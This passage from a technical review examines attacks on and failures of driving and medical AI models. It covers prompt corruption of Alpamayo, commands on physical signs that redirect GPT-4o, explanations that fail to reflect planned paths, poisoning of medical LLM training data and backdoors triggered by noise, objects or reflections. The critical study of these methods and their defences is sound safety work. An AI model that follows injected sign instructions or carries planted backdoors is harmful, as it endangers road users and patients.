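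Teymoorianfard and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo 1.5 is harder to disturb but becomes unsafe more consistently when an attack succeeds. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which they say only the newer version received, made the model depend more on the link between reasoning and path. The table fits this pattern, but the differences rest on very few scenes. Attacks on the planned action succeeded in 42.9% of 195 scenes, or about 84, so a rise of 1.19 points is one additional collision. The rises for the object and the implication are also about one scene each. The rises for doubled and missing reasoning are larger in percentage points because those attacks succeeded in only about 20 and 17 scenes, but they too amount to about one scene each, and it could be the same scene every time.

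The pattern also weakened when the researchers corrupted Alpamayo 1.5's navigation commands. Attacks changed the overall reasoning in 36.3% of scenes and the path in 12.4%, much as before. The collision rate again rose by up to about 1.5 points for most parts of the explanation. But the minimum time to collision increased by 35 to 81 milliseconds for all four parts, whereas it had decreased when they corrupted the main prompt.

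The reinforcement-learning explanation is also uncertain because NVIDIA's own account of Alpamayo 1 includes a reinforcement-learning stage. The two versions differ in the way the researchers describe only if the public Alpamayo 1 weights were trained without that stage. The versions also accept different inputs. The comparison is fair evidence that 1.5 is more stable, but it doesn't show why.

### One random corruption at each step

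In the closed-loop test, each model drove 50 clips in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. At every step, the researchers corrupted the prompt once at random, without searching for a harmful version, and used the resulting path. A trajectory attack succeeded if, for at least four steps in a row, the car was at least half a metre further from the human driver's position than in the clean run.

This happened in 36 of 50 clips (72%; 95% Wilson confidence interval 58% to 83%) with Alpamayo 1 and 24 of 50 (48%; 35% to 61%) with Alpamayo 1.5. Assuming the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% interval for the 24-point difference is about 5 to 43 points. Alpamayo 1.5 was probably more stable in the simulator too, but 50 clips are too few to estimate the margin precisely.

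Half a metre is a small deviation in a traffic lane several metres wide. With a threshold of 3 metres, which would put a car in another lane or off the road, success fell to 32% and 20%. Subtracting the clean run's error is meant to remove ordinary drift, but a single clean run can't remove all of it. If two clean runs of the same clip can end half a metre apart, some of the 72% would occur without any corruption. Comparing clean runs with each other would show how much.

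The closed-loop results for reasoning are harder to use because *ReasonBreak* reports two different sets. The main account gives success rates of 48% to 62% for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5. A later analysis gives 78% to 90% and 76% to 82%, respectively, for what it describes as the same default setting. On the higher figures, the two versions hardly differ in reasoning, and Alpamayo 1.5 has an advantage only in its path.

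Successful attacks caused three or four more collisions for Alpamayo 1 across the 50 clips. When a clean run already ended in the wrong lane or off the road, the corrupted run did so 0.4 to 1.3 seconds sooner on average. An analysis of the moments before incidents included four collisions for Alpamayo 1 and none for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with a correct prompt, and did so less under some corruptions. The simulator results therefore don't support the idea that Alpamayo 1.5 fails more dangerously when disturbed, but there were too few incidents to rule it out.

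### Why the reasoning and the path can separate

Teymoorianfard and colleagues plotted the change in reasoning against the change in the path and found only a weak correlation in both versions. Many explanations changed while the path stayed about the same, and some paths changed a lot while the explanation stayed almost the same. The four parts of the explanation, however, changed together.

The model's design allows this separation, because image information can reach the action expert without passing through the written words. Some of the separation may also come from how the reasoning and paths were measured. Two correct explanations of a busy scene can name different objects, such as a cyclist and a red light, and both can lead to the same braking. The separate language model would score this as a large change in reasoning, even though the path stayed the same. The path measure also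 misses some changes between the clean and corrupted paths, because it compares each one with the human driver's path. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them, so the true link between reasoning and path may be somewhat stronger than it appears in the plots.

### An attack or a reliability fault

Teymoorianfard and colleagues present corrupted text as something speech recognition or an in-car dialogue system could produce. That is plausible for the navigation commands of Alpamayo 1.5, but much less so for the main experiments, which corrupted the two fixed sentences that developers write into the software. Passengers don't speak those sentences, and a car maker could store them where nothing can alter them. Speech recognition also tends to make a different kind of mistake, replacing one real word with another that sounds similar, and it would not scramble the same command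 differently at every step.

The open-loop search resembles an attack because it selects the most harmful of 100 results. But an attacker would have to run the model 100 times on one scene while the car waited, and the researchers treat these rates as an upper limit. The closed-loop test has realistic timing but involves no selection by an attacker. It measures a reliability fault in which the model's driving changes when meaningless details of its prompt change.

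Correctly spelt malicious prompts, which used the text input to give the car dangerous orders directly, had little effect on either version. The ratings for changed reasoning averaged between 0.08 and 0.19, and the path error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres, slightly below the 0.93 metres for the neutral prompt. Adding typing noise to the malicious prompts gave about the same success rates as adding it to the neutral one.

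This eases the concern about malicious instructions but suggests that the main prompt does little to direct the car. If the prompt is always the same two sentences, training does not require the model to learn what they mean. The model may still react to unfamiliar wording, as it might to an unfamiliar pattern in an image.

### Cleaning the text

As a defence, Teymoorianfard and colleagues apply fixed rules to the text before it reaches the model. The rules convert it to lower case, delete symbols and extra spaces, replace each damaged word with the closest match from a short list, and restore basic formatting. This takes almost no time. The researchers decided against using another language model to correct the text because it would be too slow for driving, and against filters that discard strange text because these would leave the car without an instruction.

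The cleaner lowered the attack's success rate against the overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%, a useful gain for such a simple measure, but one that leaves the problem unsolved. Some of the remaining successes may come from damage the rules can't repair, such as a word so scrambled that its closest match is the wrong one. The rest could come from the model's ordinary variation over 100 runs, which cleaning the text would not remove. Running the correct prompt through the same procedure would separate the two causes.

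The short word list suits a fixed prompt, although storing a protected copy of the prompt would work even better. It suits navigation less well, because the cleaner would replace any street name missing from the list with another word, and could change a badly misspelt "right" to "left". The researchers also point out that the cleaner does not protect against attackers who adapt to its rules, changes of meaning in correctly spelt text, or altered images.

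### Instructions that choose the route

Changes in meaning matter more for models that steer by their instructions. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested two such models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in the CARLA simulator, changing only the instructions and keeping the route, weather, traffic and random seed fixed. Paraphrases kept the meaning, vague versions dropped details such as the direction of a turn, noisy versions contained typing errors, and misleading versions told the car to override its navigation and do something else.

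The table shows the driving score with the original instructions and how much each kind of rewriting changes it. The short track is a reduced version of the full one.

| Instruction | LMDrive, short | LMDrive, full | BEVDriver, short | BEVDriver, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 70.40 | 35.63 | 70.20 | 48.90 |
| Paraphrase | −14.94 | +5.11 | −8.98 | −5.59 |
| Vague | −15.18 | −7.10 | −9.76 | −17.65 |
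| Noisy | −14.37 | +9.44 | −0.53 | −6.12 |
| Misleading | −33.64 | −4.40 | −32.50 | −14.25 |

Typing errors in the instructions lowered LMDrive's score by 14.37 points on the short track but raised it by 9.44 on the full one. A misspelt instruction can't contain more information than the original, so the gain is probably due to chance. LMDrive completed less than half of the full routes on average, and a small difference in how a turn begins can determine whether the car gets stuck. When GPT-4o was used instead of templates to write the noisy instructions, the score on the full track fell by 5.04 points. These results are good evidence that both models are sensitive to wording, but they only weakly indicate how much any one kind of wording lowers the score.

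The losses came mostly from unfinished routes. With paraphrased instructions on the full track, BEVDriver's share of the route completed fell from 59.7% to 45.2%, while its infraction score improved from 0.820 to 0.957. A car that leaves its route early has fewer chances to break a rule, so the better infraction score is not evidence of safer driving.

The large drop for misleading instructions is hard to call a failure of robustness. The model receives the order to turn right instead of left through the same channel as every other instruction, and a passenger who has changed their mind might say the same thing. Hamid and colleagues score the car against the original route, so following the new instruction counts as an error. Vague instructions raise a similar problem, because no driver can tell which way to go from "make a turn up ahead". A safe model would ask or continue straight, but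 the driving score gives no credit for either.

False instructions can send LMDrive and BEVDriver the wrong way because instructions decide their route. Alpamayo was largely unaffected by malicious wording in its main prompt, which never decides the route. Tests of Alpamayo 1.5's navigation input used only typing noise, so they don't show whether it would follow a clear but false command.

### Commands on signs

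An attacker outside the car cannot access its text input but can hold up a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) tested whether a VLM that controls a vehicle would follow instructions on a sign. For driving, two general models without extra driving training, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, answered questions from DriveLM that lead from the objects in the scene to an action.

The attack needs only the target model's answers. A language model proposes short phrases and learns from the ones that fail. A search then adjusts the sign's colours and looks for one sign that works in several images. The researchers tested the signs on new images and also printed signs for a small robot car that faced another robot and should have stopped. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's action.

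| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New driving images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Attacks succeeded less often against InternVL, but it chose the wrong action in a third of the driving images with no sign present. The attacks may have failed more often because InternVL reads signs less well, the explanation Burbano and colleagues favour. If so, better reading would make a model easier to command, as it seemed to with faint text in medical images.

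Burbano and colleagues conclude that a sign's wording matters more than its appearance, though the difference was small in driving. When the attacker wanted GPT-4o to drive on, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours worked 66% of the time, a random phrase from the same list in optimised colours 58%, and the full attack 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the paper's examples, so bystanders might not understand a sign that the model follows.

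The robot results are based on the model's decision for each photograph from the robot's camera, so they count bad decisions rather than crashes. The comparison scenes had no sign, but a sign with harmless text would have been a better control. In a closed-loop simulation, a drone choosing a roof to land on always chose the safe one when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the unsafe one in 92% of runs.

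Ignoring all text would stop these attacks but make the car worse at driving, since road workers and police use written signs to direct traffic. Requiring proof of who wrote a sign isn't practical on a public street. Burbano and colleagues argue that the model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation. GPT-4o failed at this even when it had the relevant facts. In one example, GPT-4o's output included a warning that a robot might collide if it moved forward, then instructed the robot to proceed because a sign suggested this was safe.

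### Written reasoning as a safety check

In that example, a supervisor who read GPT-4o's explanation could have caught the mistake, because it mentioned both the danger and the sign, and the action came from the same text. In a model with a separate action expert, the written reasoning is a less reliable check on the action. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in open-loop tests, altered camera images can change the path Alpamayo 1.5 plans while its written reasoning stays identical.

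Even when the inputs are unaltered, Alpamayo 1.5's explanations leave out a lot about the path it plans. Feng and colleagues gave another language model only the explanations for 1,181 unaltered clips and had it predict whether the planned path would come to a stop. It was right 84.3% of the time. Always predicting that the car would keep moving would have been right 75.5% of the time, so reading the explanations added about 9 points. In 36.9% of the clips, the same explanation also appeared word for word in a clip with the opposite outcome.

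The most common explanation, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips. The planned trajectories in those clips covered 10 to 208 metres in 6.4 seconds, an average speed of about 6 to 117 km/h. The explanation can be true at any of those speeds, so a supervisor can't use it to check whether the planned speed is right.

An alarm based on changes in the reasoning would also go off too often. In the corrupted open-loop scenes, most of Alpamayo 1's explanations could change without any rise in collisions, and a car on the road has no explanation from uncorrupted input to compare with. The written reasoning can still expose some errors, such as an obstacle the model never mentions, and it helps engineers investigate failures. But a sensible explanation is weak evidence of a safe path, so a safety check has to test the path itself against the positions of nearby road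 users. If those positions come from the same image encoder, an altered image could cause errors in the check too, which is a reason to take them from separate sensors or a separate model.

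## Poisoned training data and backdoors

The attacks described so far all change the input to a finished model. An attacker can also change the data or weights from which developers build the model. This may cause a general fault, such as a tendency to repeat false claims about vaccines, or a backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger chosen by the attacker (a pattern, object or phrase) appears.

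### Where an attacker can get in

General language models learn from web text, which anyone can publish. Medical and driving models then learn from smaller, curated collections, which an employee or a data supplier could alter. Many developers skip most of this training and download a checkpoint, a file of trained weights. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a version of the open language model GPT-J. Its creators edited the weights directly so that certain words would trigger false information, then put the model on Hugging Face to show how easily someone might download it. Prompt learning creates another opportunity for attack when a hospital sends a few labelled images to an outside firm and receives a small set of trained embeddings for its own frozen model.

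The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the backdoor success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted answer. Careful studies exclude images for which the planted answer is correct. If those images were included, a perfect model that ignored the trigger would still have a backdoor success rate of 11% with nine equally common classes.

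*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* lists success rates of 70% to 95% for poisoning attacks on convolutional networks in medical imaging, using 100 to 500 poisoned images. The underlying experiments used standard datasets of everyday photographs as well as some medical datasets, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often attacks would succeed on medical scans.

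### False medical text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*), summarised by AHRQ PSNet (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in The Pile, a popular training dataset that includes medical literature as well as general text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team generated 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false text about vaccines, harmful content increased by 4.8%.

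The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, or 500 tokens each. Poisoning 0.001% of the data for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, such as the largest LLaMA 2, would take 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of that length. TechSpot quotes the same number from the researchers, who estimated that generating the articles would cost under $100. In a hospital's collection of 10,000 reports, however, 0.001% is a tenth of one report. A poisoning rate is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort unless the size of the dataset is also known.

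The 4.8% rise could be in percentage points or relative to the clean model's rate. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this poisoning rate. If both figures describe the same test, a rise of 4.8 percentage points means that poisoning roughly tripled the share of bad answers, from a little over 2%. A relative rise would mean that almost 7% of the clean model's answers were already wrong and poisoning added about a third of a percentage point. The poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

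*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same after poisoning. Damage limited to one topic may barely change the total score. If 2% of the questions in an exam concern vaccines and poisoning makes the model miss an extra tenth of those, its score falls by only 0.2 points. Many benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, so they don't test the free-text answers that cause the harm.

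Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations such as which drug treats which condition. It works on the finished text, so it can catch ordinary mistakes as well as planted ones. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its recall as 91.9%, so it flagged about 92 of every 100 harmful passages. Its precision was 81.3%, so about 19 of every 100 flagged passages were harmless. The paper reports an F1 score, which combines the two, of 85.7%, although these values give 86.3%.

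Precision would be lower in a clinic if harmful answers were rarer there than in the test. If half the test passages were harmful, the check flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, among 1,000 answers of which 50 were harmful, it would catch 46 and raise about 200 false alarms, so fewer than one in five alarms would be correct.

This attack requires less access than any other in this section, because the attacker only has to publish text and wait for a developer to collect it. But the researchers replaced text in the dataset directly, so the experiment does not show how many false articles would get past a developer's filters. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions injected at the time of use are often the more pressing risk for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

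### A backdoor in a learned prompt

A tester who asks a model about vaccines may discover that it was trained on false text about them. A backdoor is harder to find because it affects the model's output only when the input contains a trigger. In *BAPLe*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in medical versions of CLIP without changing any of the models' weights.

These models classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a short text for each class, such as "a histopathology image of tumour". Prompt learning replaces the fixed wording around the class name with a few trainable embeddings. BAPLe trains these embeddings together with a faint noise pattern:

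$$\min_{P,\,\delta} \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f(x;P),\,y\big) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f(B(x);P),\,y^*\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

P is the learned prompt, δ is the noise, and B(x) is the image with the noise and a small visible patch added. The first sum rewards the correct label y on clean images, and the second rewards the attacker's chosen label y* on poisoned ones. The noise moves the image's embedding and the prompt moves the class embeddings, so together they can bring a poisoned image close to the wrong class. The noise limit was 8/255, and the patch measured 24 × 24 pixels.

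Hanif and colleagues tested MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP on three collections of chest X-rays, and PLIP and QuiltNet on three collections of tissue images. They trained each prompt on 32 images per class and tried every class as the target. The backdoor succeeded on 96.5% to 100% of triggered X-rays.

The backdoor attack needed very few poisoned images. For the nine classes of colorectal tissue in the Kather collection, Hanif and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5%, "equating to" 8 of 288 images, but 8 images are 2.8% and 5% would be about 14. The claim of over 90% success holds either way, because the backdoor in PLIP had a success rate of 95.2% when 3% of the images were poisoned. The success rate fell to 71.9% at 2% and to 58.6% at 1%, or about three images.

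Only the noise in the trigger can be described as imperceptible, since the patch is visible. In the PLIP test, the patch alone succeeded 82.8% of the time, the noise alone 93.7%, and both together 99.9%. An attacker could therefore hide the trigger completely by dropping the patch, and the success rate would fall by only about 6 percentage points.

BAPLe requires considerable access. Hanif and colleagues describe an attacker who can poison a small part of the training data, but the attacker must also control how the prompt is trained and have the encoder's weights to compute the noise. That fits their example of a dishonest firm that supplies prompts to hospitals better than it fits an outsider who slips a few images into a collection. The attacker must also add the noise to a patient's scan later, somewhere between the scanner and the model.

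Someone with that much access to a scan could use an ordinary universal perturbation without planting a backdoor. UTAP, the noise pattern that disrupted seven pathology encoders, needed a larger perturbation budget and did not let the attacker choose which wrong answer appeared, whereas a backdoor does. Optimising the same noise against an unpoisoned prompt would show how much of BAPLe's success comes from the backdoor.

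### Sharing and repairing an infected prompt

A learned prompt is a small file that users can easily share. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, repeated the attack, moved infected prompts between models, and tried to repair them. Their team overlaps with the original one and is at the same university, so the follow-up is not a fully independent replication.

Their repair, DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean, labelled images by minimising

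$$L_{\text{ce}} - L_{\text{fd}}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the average squared distance between the class embeddings from the new prompt and those from the infected prompt. Subtracting it pushes the new prompt away from the infected one. The encoders stay frozen. The table shows accuracy on clean images and the backdoor success rate before and after the repair.

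| Model and images | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, infected | Backdoor success, infected | Clean accuracy, repaired | Backdoor success, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 83.3% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% | 68.0% | 33.4% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 50.5% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100.0% | 83.4% | 54.4% |
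| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% | 57.7% | 30.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% | 35.9% | 42.5% |
| PLIP, Kather | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 94.3% | 21.2% |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 81.1% | 83.4% | 96.4% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 92.0% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.7% | 36.9% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 89.9% | 89.3% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 66.6% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 82.9% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 86.9% | 51.6% |
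| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 66.4% |

The attack again succeeded more than 90% of the time in every combination except QuiltNet on DigestPath. Accuracy on clean images was usually close to that of a prompt without the backdoor, so a hospital that tested only clean images would usually miss the attack. The exception was MedCLIP on MIMIC, where accuracy fell by 11 points, which careful validation should catch.

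The repair lowered the attack's average success rate from 96% to 40%, but a scan with the trigger would still often get the attacker's diagnosis. On QuiltNet, simple JPEG compression worked better than the repair on two of the three collections, although it lowered clean accuracy on Kather by 12 points.

Some of the backdoor remains even though the encoders were never altered and the prompt is new. This is probably because the noise still works as an ordinary universal perturbation, since the attack optimised it against the same encoder that the hospital still uses. A new prompt cannot remove that weakness from the encoder. Khan and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the repair for future work.

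To measure transfer, they moved the infected prompt and noise unchanged to a second model and compared the success rate with that of an attack built on the second model. The success rate was less than 10 points lower when the attack moved from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, but the backdoor became much weaker in the other direction. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, transfer was weakest on Kather and strongest on DigestPath, where the success rate was almost unchanged.

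However, clean accuracy fell substantially on DigestPath when the prompt moved. A model that gave the attacker's answer for most images, with or without the trigger, would produce the same pattern. Such a model would be a broken classifier rather than a hidden backdoor, and a hospital would probably notice it. Measuring the share of clean images that receive the target label would distinguish the two cases.

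### Everyday objects as triggers in driving

The trigger in BAPLe has to be added to a digital image. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead uses objects that anyone can carry into a street. Its attack, BadVLMDriver, makes a VLM recommend sudden braking or acceleration when a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant is in view.

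The researchers started with 3,000 driving photographs from nuScenes. An image-editing model added the trigger object to each one, and a language model rewrote the original advice, for example from "slow down" to "accelerate suddenly". They trained the VLM on both these samples and the unedited photographs with their original advice, to teach it to change its answer only when the object was present. Without the unedited photographs, the model gave the dangerous advice on 96% to 100% of ordinary images, which would make the backdoor obvious.

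The attack targeted two general VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. On 1,000 other nuScenes images, with triggers added by the same editing method, success rates ranged from 57.1% to 89.5%. The test on real photographs is more convincing, because a model could in principle learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the object. In that test, 92 of 100 photographs of people holding balloons led LLaVA to generate advice to accelerate suddenly.

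The attack is less stealthy than it sounds. In the nuScenes balloon-trigger test, LLaVA also recommended sudden acceleration on 1.1% of images without a balloon. A car that consulted the model once a second would get this advice about every minute and a half on average, so road testing would probably reveal it. MiniGPT-4 made no such false recommendations in the same test, but its backdoor succeeded less often, at 78.7%.

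Ni and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the model and controls its training. The attacker then needs no access to the car, only a suitable object in view. The tests used still images and scored the model's written advice, so they show that a physical object can activate the backdoor, but not that a moving car would follow the resulting advice.

### Reflections that lengthen the answer

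A backdoor can also delay a correct answer. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) overlaid faint images of objects such as cars and bicycles on front-camera pictures from DriveLM to imitate windscreen reflections. They then put irrelevant text before the correct answers. One version began with a promise to tell a funny story, and the other contained an instruction to the user to update the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL and LLaMA-Adapter on the altered data.

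With 10% of the training images poisoned, the models produced the planted text in 0% to 46% of triggered cases, depending on the model, trigger object and text. In separate tests of LLaMA-Adapter with a bicycle as the trigger, the success rate rose from 2.9% when 5% of the images were poisoned to 70.9% when 20% were. The results for the two planted texts are identical at poisoning rates of 5%, 15% and 20%, which suggests the table reports the same runs twice.

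The attacker must control a much larger share of the data than in BAPLe, and the effect is smaller. Liu and colleagues measured the delay by counting words. In their example, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words. The update message was often the more successful of the two texts, but as quoted it has only ten words, so it would add little to an answer of that length. Limiting answer length would not be a good defence, because the planted text comes first and the limit could cut off the useful part.

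Liu and colleagues conclude that the models otherwise perform normally. This is plausible for LLaMA-Adapter, whose answer-quality score stayed between 70 and 73 at the 10% rate. But Qwen2-VL's score ranged from 25 to 72, so some versions of the attack seem to have damaged it in ways an ordinary test would reveal. All the reflections were digital, and the researchers tested no defences.

The backdoors in both driving studies target text output, but a VLA also outputs movements, and experiments with robots suggest that a backdoor can control those too. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes an attack that makes a robot release its gripper whenever the trigger appears, and introduces another that aims to make the robot carry out a sequence of actions the attacker chooses. According to *State Backdoor* (2026), earlier attacks on VLAs assume access to the training process. For driving, *Multimodal Backdoor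 Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses graffiti as a trigger, describes stealthy backdoors as largely unexplored.

### Whether later fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data never penalises the model for giving the planted answer, because the data contains no triggers. Such fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor only as a side effect of changing the weights that produce it.

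Ni and colleagues tested whether further training on clean images would weaken the football-triggered backdoor in LLaVA. Before this training, the backdoor succeeded 70.5% of the time for braking and 65.2% for acceleration. They trained the model on 600 to 3,000 samples from rear cameras. The success rate generally fell as the number of samples rose, and it was close to zero with 3,000.

They consider this defence infeasible for carmakers that rely on other companies' models, because it takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model. That seems too pessimistic, because the attack started from just 3,000 photographs and a carmaker that buys a general model would probably fine-tune it on its own footage anyway. But the test covers only one model and one trigger, and the attack was not designed to survive further training.

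The result also depends on where the backdoor is. LLaVA's image encoder stays frozen during this kind of training, so the attack changed only the language model and the projection layer, and the clean training then changed the same parts. If the backdoor were in a frozen pathology encoder, training a new head would not change the weights that contain it. The head might learn to ignore the affected features, but training on clean slides would not specifically encourage this.

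A buyer would also struggle to tell whether fine-tuning had removed the backdoor. Ni and colleagues could measure the attack's remaining success rate because they knew the trigger was a football. A hospital or carmaker that does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which in most of these experiments looked normal even before fine-tuning.

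## Failures without an attacker

Models also fail on images that nobody has tampered with. Some of these failures come from degraded images, as in the tests by Cui and colleagues. Others happen because a model has learned to rely on the wrong cue, such as the hospital that prepared a slide or a car's current speed. Reliance on a wrong cue is harder to detect, because the model scores well on any test set in which the cue still predicts the right answer.

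### How an embedding records the hospital

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which affects the colour and texture of every tile. Training an encoder without labels does not teach it that these differences matter less than the difference between healthy and cancerous tissue. In DINOv2 training, for example, the student network has to match the teacher's output on another crop of the same tile. Both crops have the same stain, so encoding information about the stain helps the student match the teacher.

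Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, examined how the encoder Phikon-v2 embeds lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. Tiles from the three hospitals with the same scanner formed one cloud. The other two hospitals each had a different scanner, and their tiles formed two separate clouds. When the researchers grouped the embeddings automatically, the groups partly matched the hospitals but did not match the presence of cancer at all.

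This is harmless if the head's predictions don't depend on the hospital, but they can when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. If a cancer centre supplies most of the tumours and a screening clinic most of the healthy tissue, a head can do well by detecting the cancer centre's stain. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

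### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index to measure whether biology or the hospital has more influence on an encoder's embeddings. For each tile, they found the k = 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. The index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same hospital, each added up over all n tiles:

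$$R_k = \frac{B_1 + B_2 + \dots + B_n}{H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_n}$$

B₁ is the number of the first tile's k neighbours with the same cancer type, and H₁ is the number from the same hospital. B₂, H₂ and so on are the same counts for the other tiles. The table shows the ten nearest neighbours of one tile under two imaginary encoders.

| Neighbours of the tile | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type, same hospital | 5 | 5 |
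| Same cancer type, different hospital | 1 | 3 |
| Different cancer type, same hospital | 3 | 1 |
| Different cancer type, different hospital | 1 | 1 |

Encoder A places the tile near 5 + 1 = 6 tiles of the same cancer type and 5 + 3 = 8 from the same hospital, so its index is 6/8 = 0.75. Encoder B's index is 8/6 = 1.33.

De Jong and colleagues used 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five hospitals, although not every hospital supplied every type. In this dataset, an encoder that ignored the hospital completely would score only about 4, because about a quarter of the neighbours with the same cancer type would come from the same hospital by chance. De Jong and colleagues write that the index would approach infinity in that case. A score of 1 means that neither cancer type nor hospital outweighs the other. It is not a sign of quality, because an encoder that placed tiles at random would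 also score about 1.

Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

The hospital a tile came from also influenced the mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified breast and colon tiles by a vote among their nearest neighbours, then checked which hospitals the neighbours of the wrong type came from. If the hospital had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the tile's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

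A trained head can ignore parts of the embedding that a nearest-neighbour vote has to use. De Jong and colleagues found that tiles the vote misclassified because of their hospital were also more often misclassified by a trained linear classifier. This is weak evidence that the hospital caused both errors, because an ambiguous tile would be hard for any classifier.

### Twenty encoders and a revised index

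The original index counts neighbours that share both the cancer type and the hospital on both sides of its ratio, although there is no way to tell which of the two brought them close. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) uses a revised index in its benchmark, PathoROB. The revised index considers only neighbours that share exactly one of the two, and gives the proportion of these that share the cancer type. Encoder A in the example would score 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 and encoder B 0.75. The revised index runs from 0 to 1, so its scores are not comparable with Virchow2's 1.2 on the original.

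Kömen and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders they tested, using 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) gives the range of the encoders' scores as 0.463 to 0.877 and the correlation between robustness and training data size as 0.692. But more data does not always help. When Filiot and colleagues ran the benchmark, Phikon-v2, trained on 460 million tiles, and Phikon, trained on 40 million, both scored about 0.47. According to BIFOLD, larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models that combine images and text. The variety of hospitals may therefore matter more than the number of tiles.

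An average score can hide large differences between collections of slides. In the same tests by Filiot and colleagues, UNI2-h scored 0.92 on one collection but 0.54 on Camelyon, the lymph-node collection. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows that the Camelyon figure is also less reliable than it looks. For Camelyon, the benchmark uses only the 11 nearest neighbours of each tile, and nearly all of them have the same diagnosis and come from the same hospital as the tile. Only 13% of tiles had any neighbour that counted towards UNI2-h's score. Across the 20 encoders tested in the paper, this share ranged from 10% to 46%, so the benchmark compares encoders on different tiles.

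Their alternative, CRoMa, gives every tile a score by searching further out. Let d_bio be the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and d_hosp the average distance to the five nearest tiles with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. The score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{hosp}} - d_{\text{bio}}}{d_{\text{hosp}} + d_{\text{bio}}}$$

If d_hosp is 0.3 and d_bio is 0.2, the score is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. On Camelyon, the two best encoders, Virchow2 and CONCH, had this median score. Thirteen of the 20 encoders had positive medians, but every encoder had some tiles for which the hospital mattered more than the diagnosis. GenBio-PathFM had the fewest tiles with scores of zero or below, at 9% of the total.

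The old and new measures ranked the encoders almost identically, so the revised index is still useful for choosing between models, but not for identifying the tiles on which a chosen model is likely to fail.

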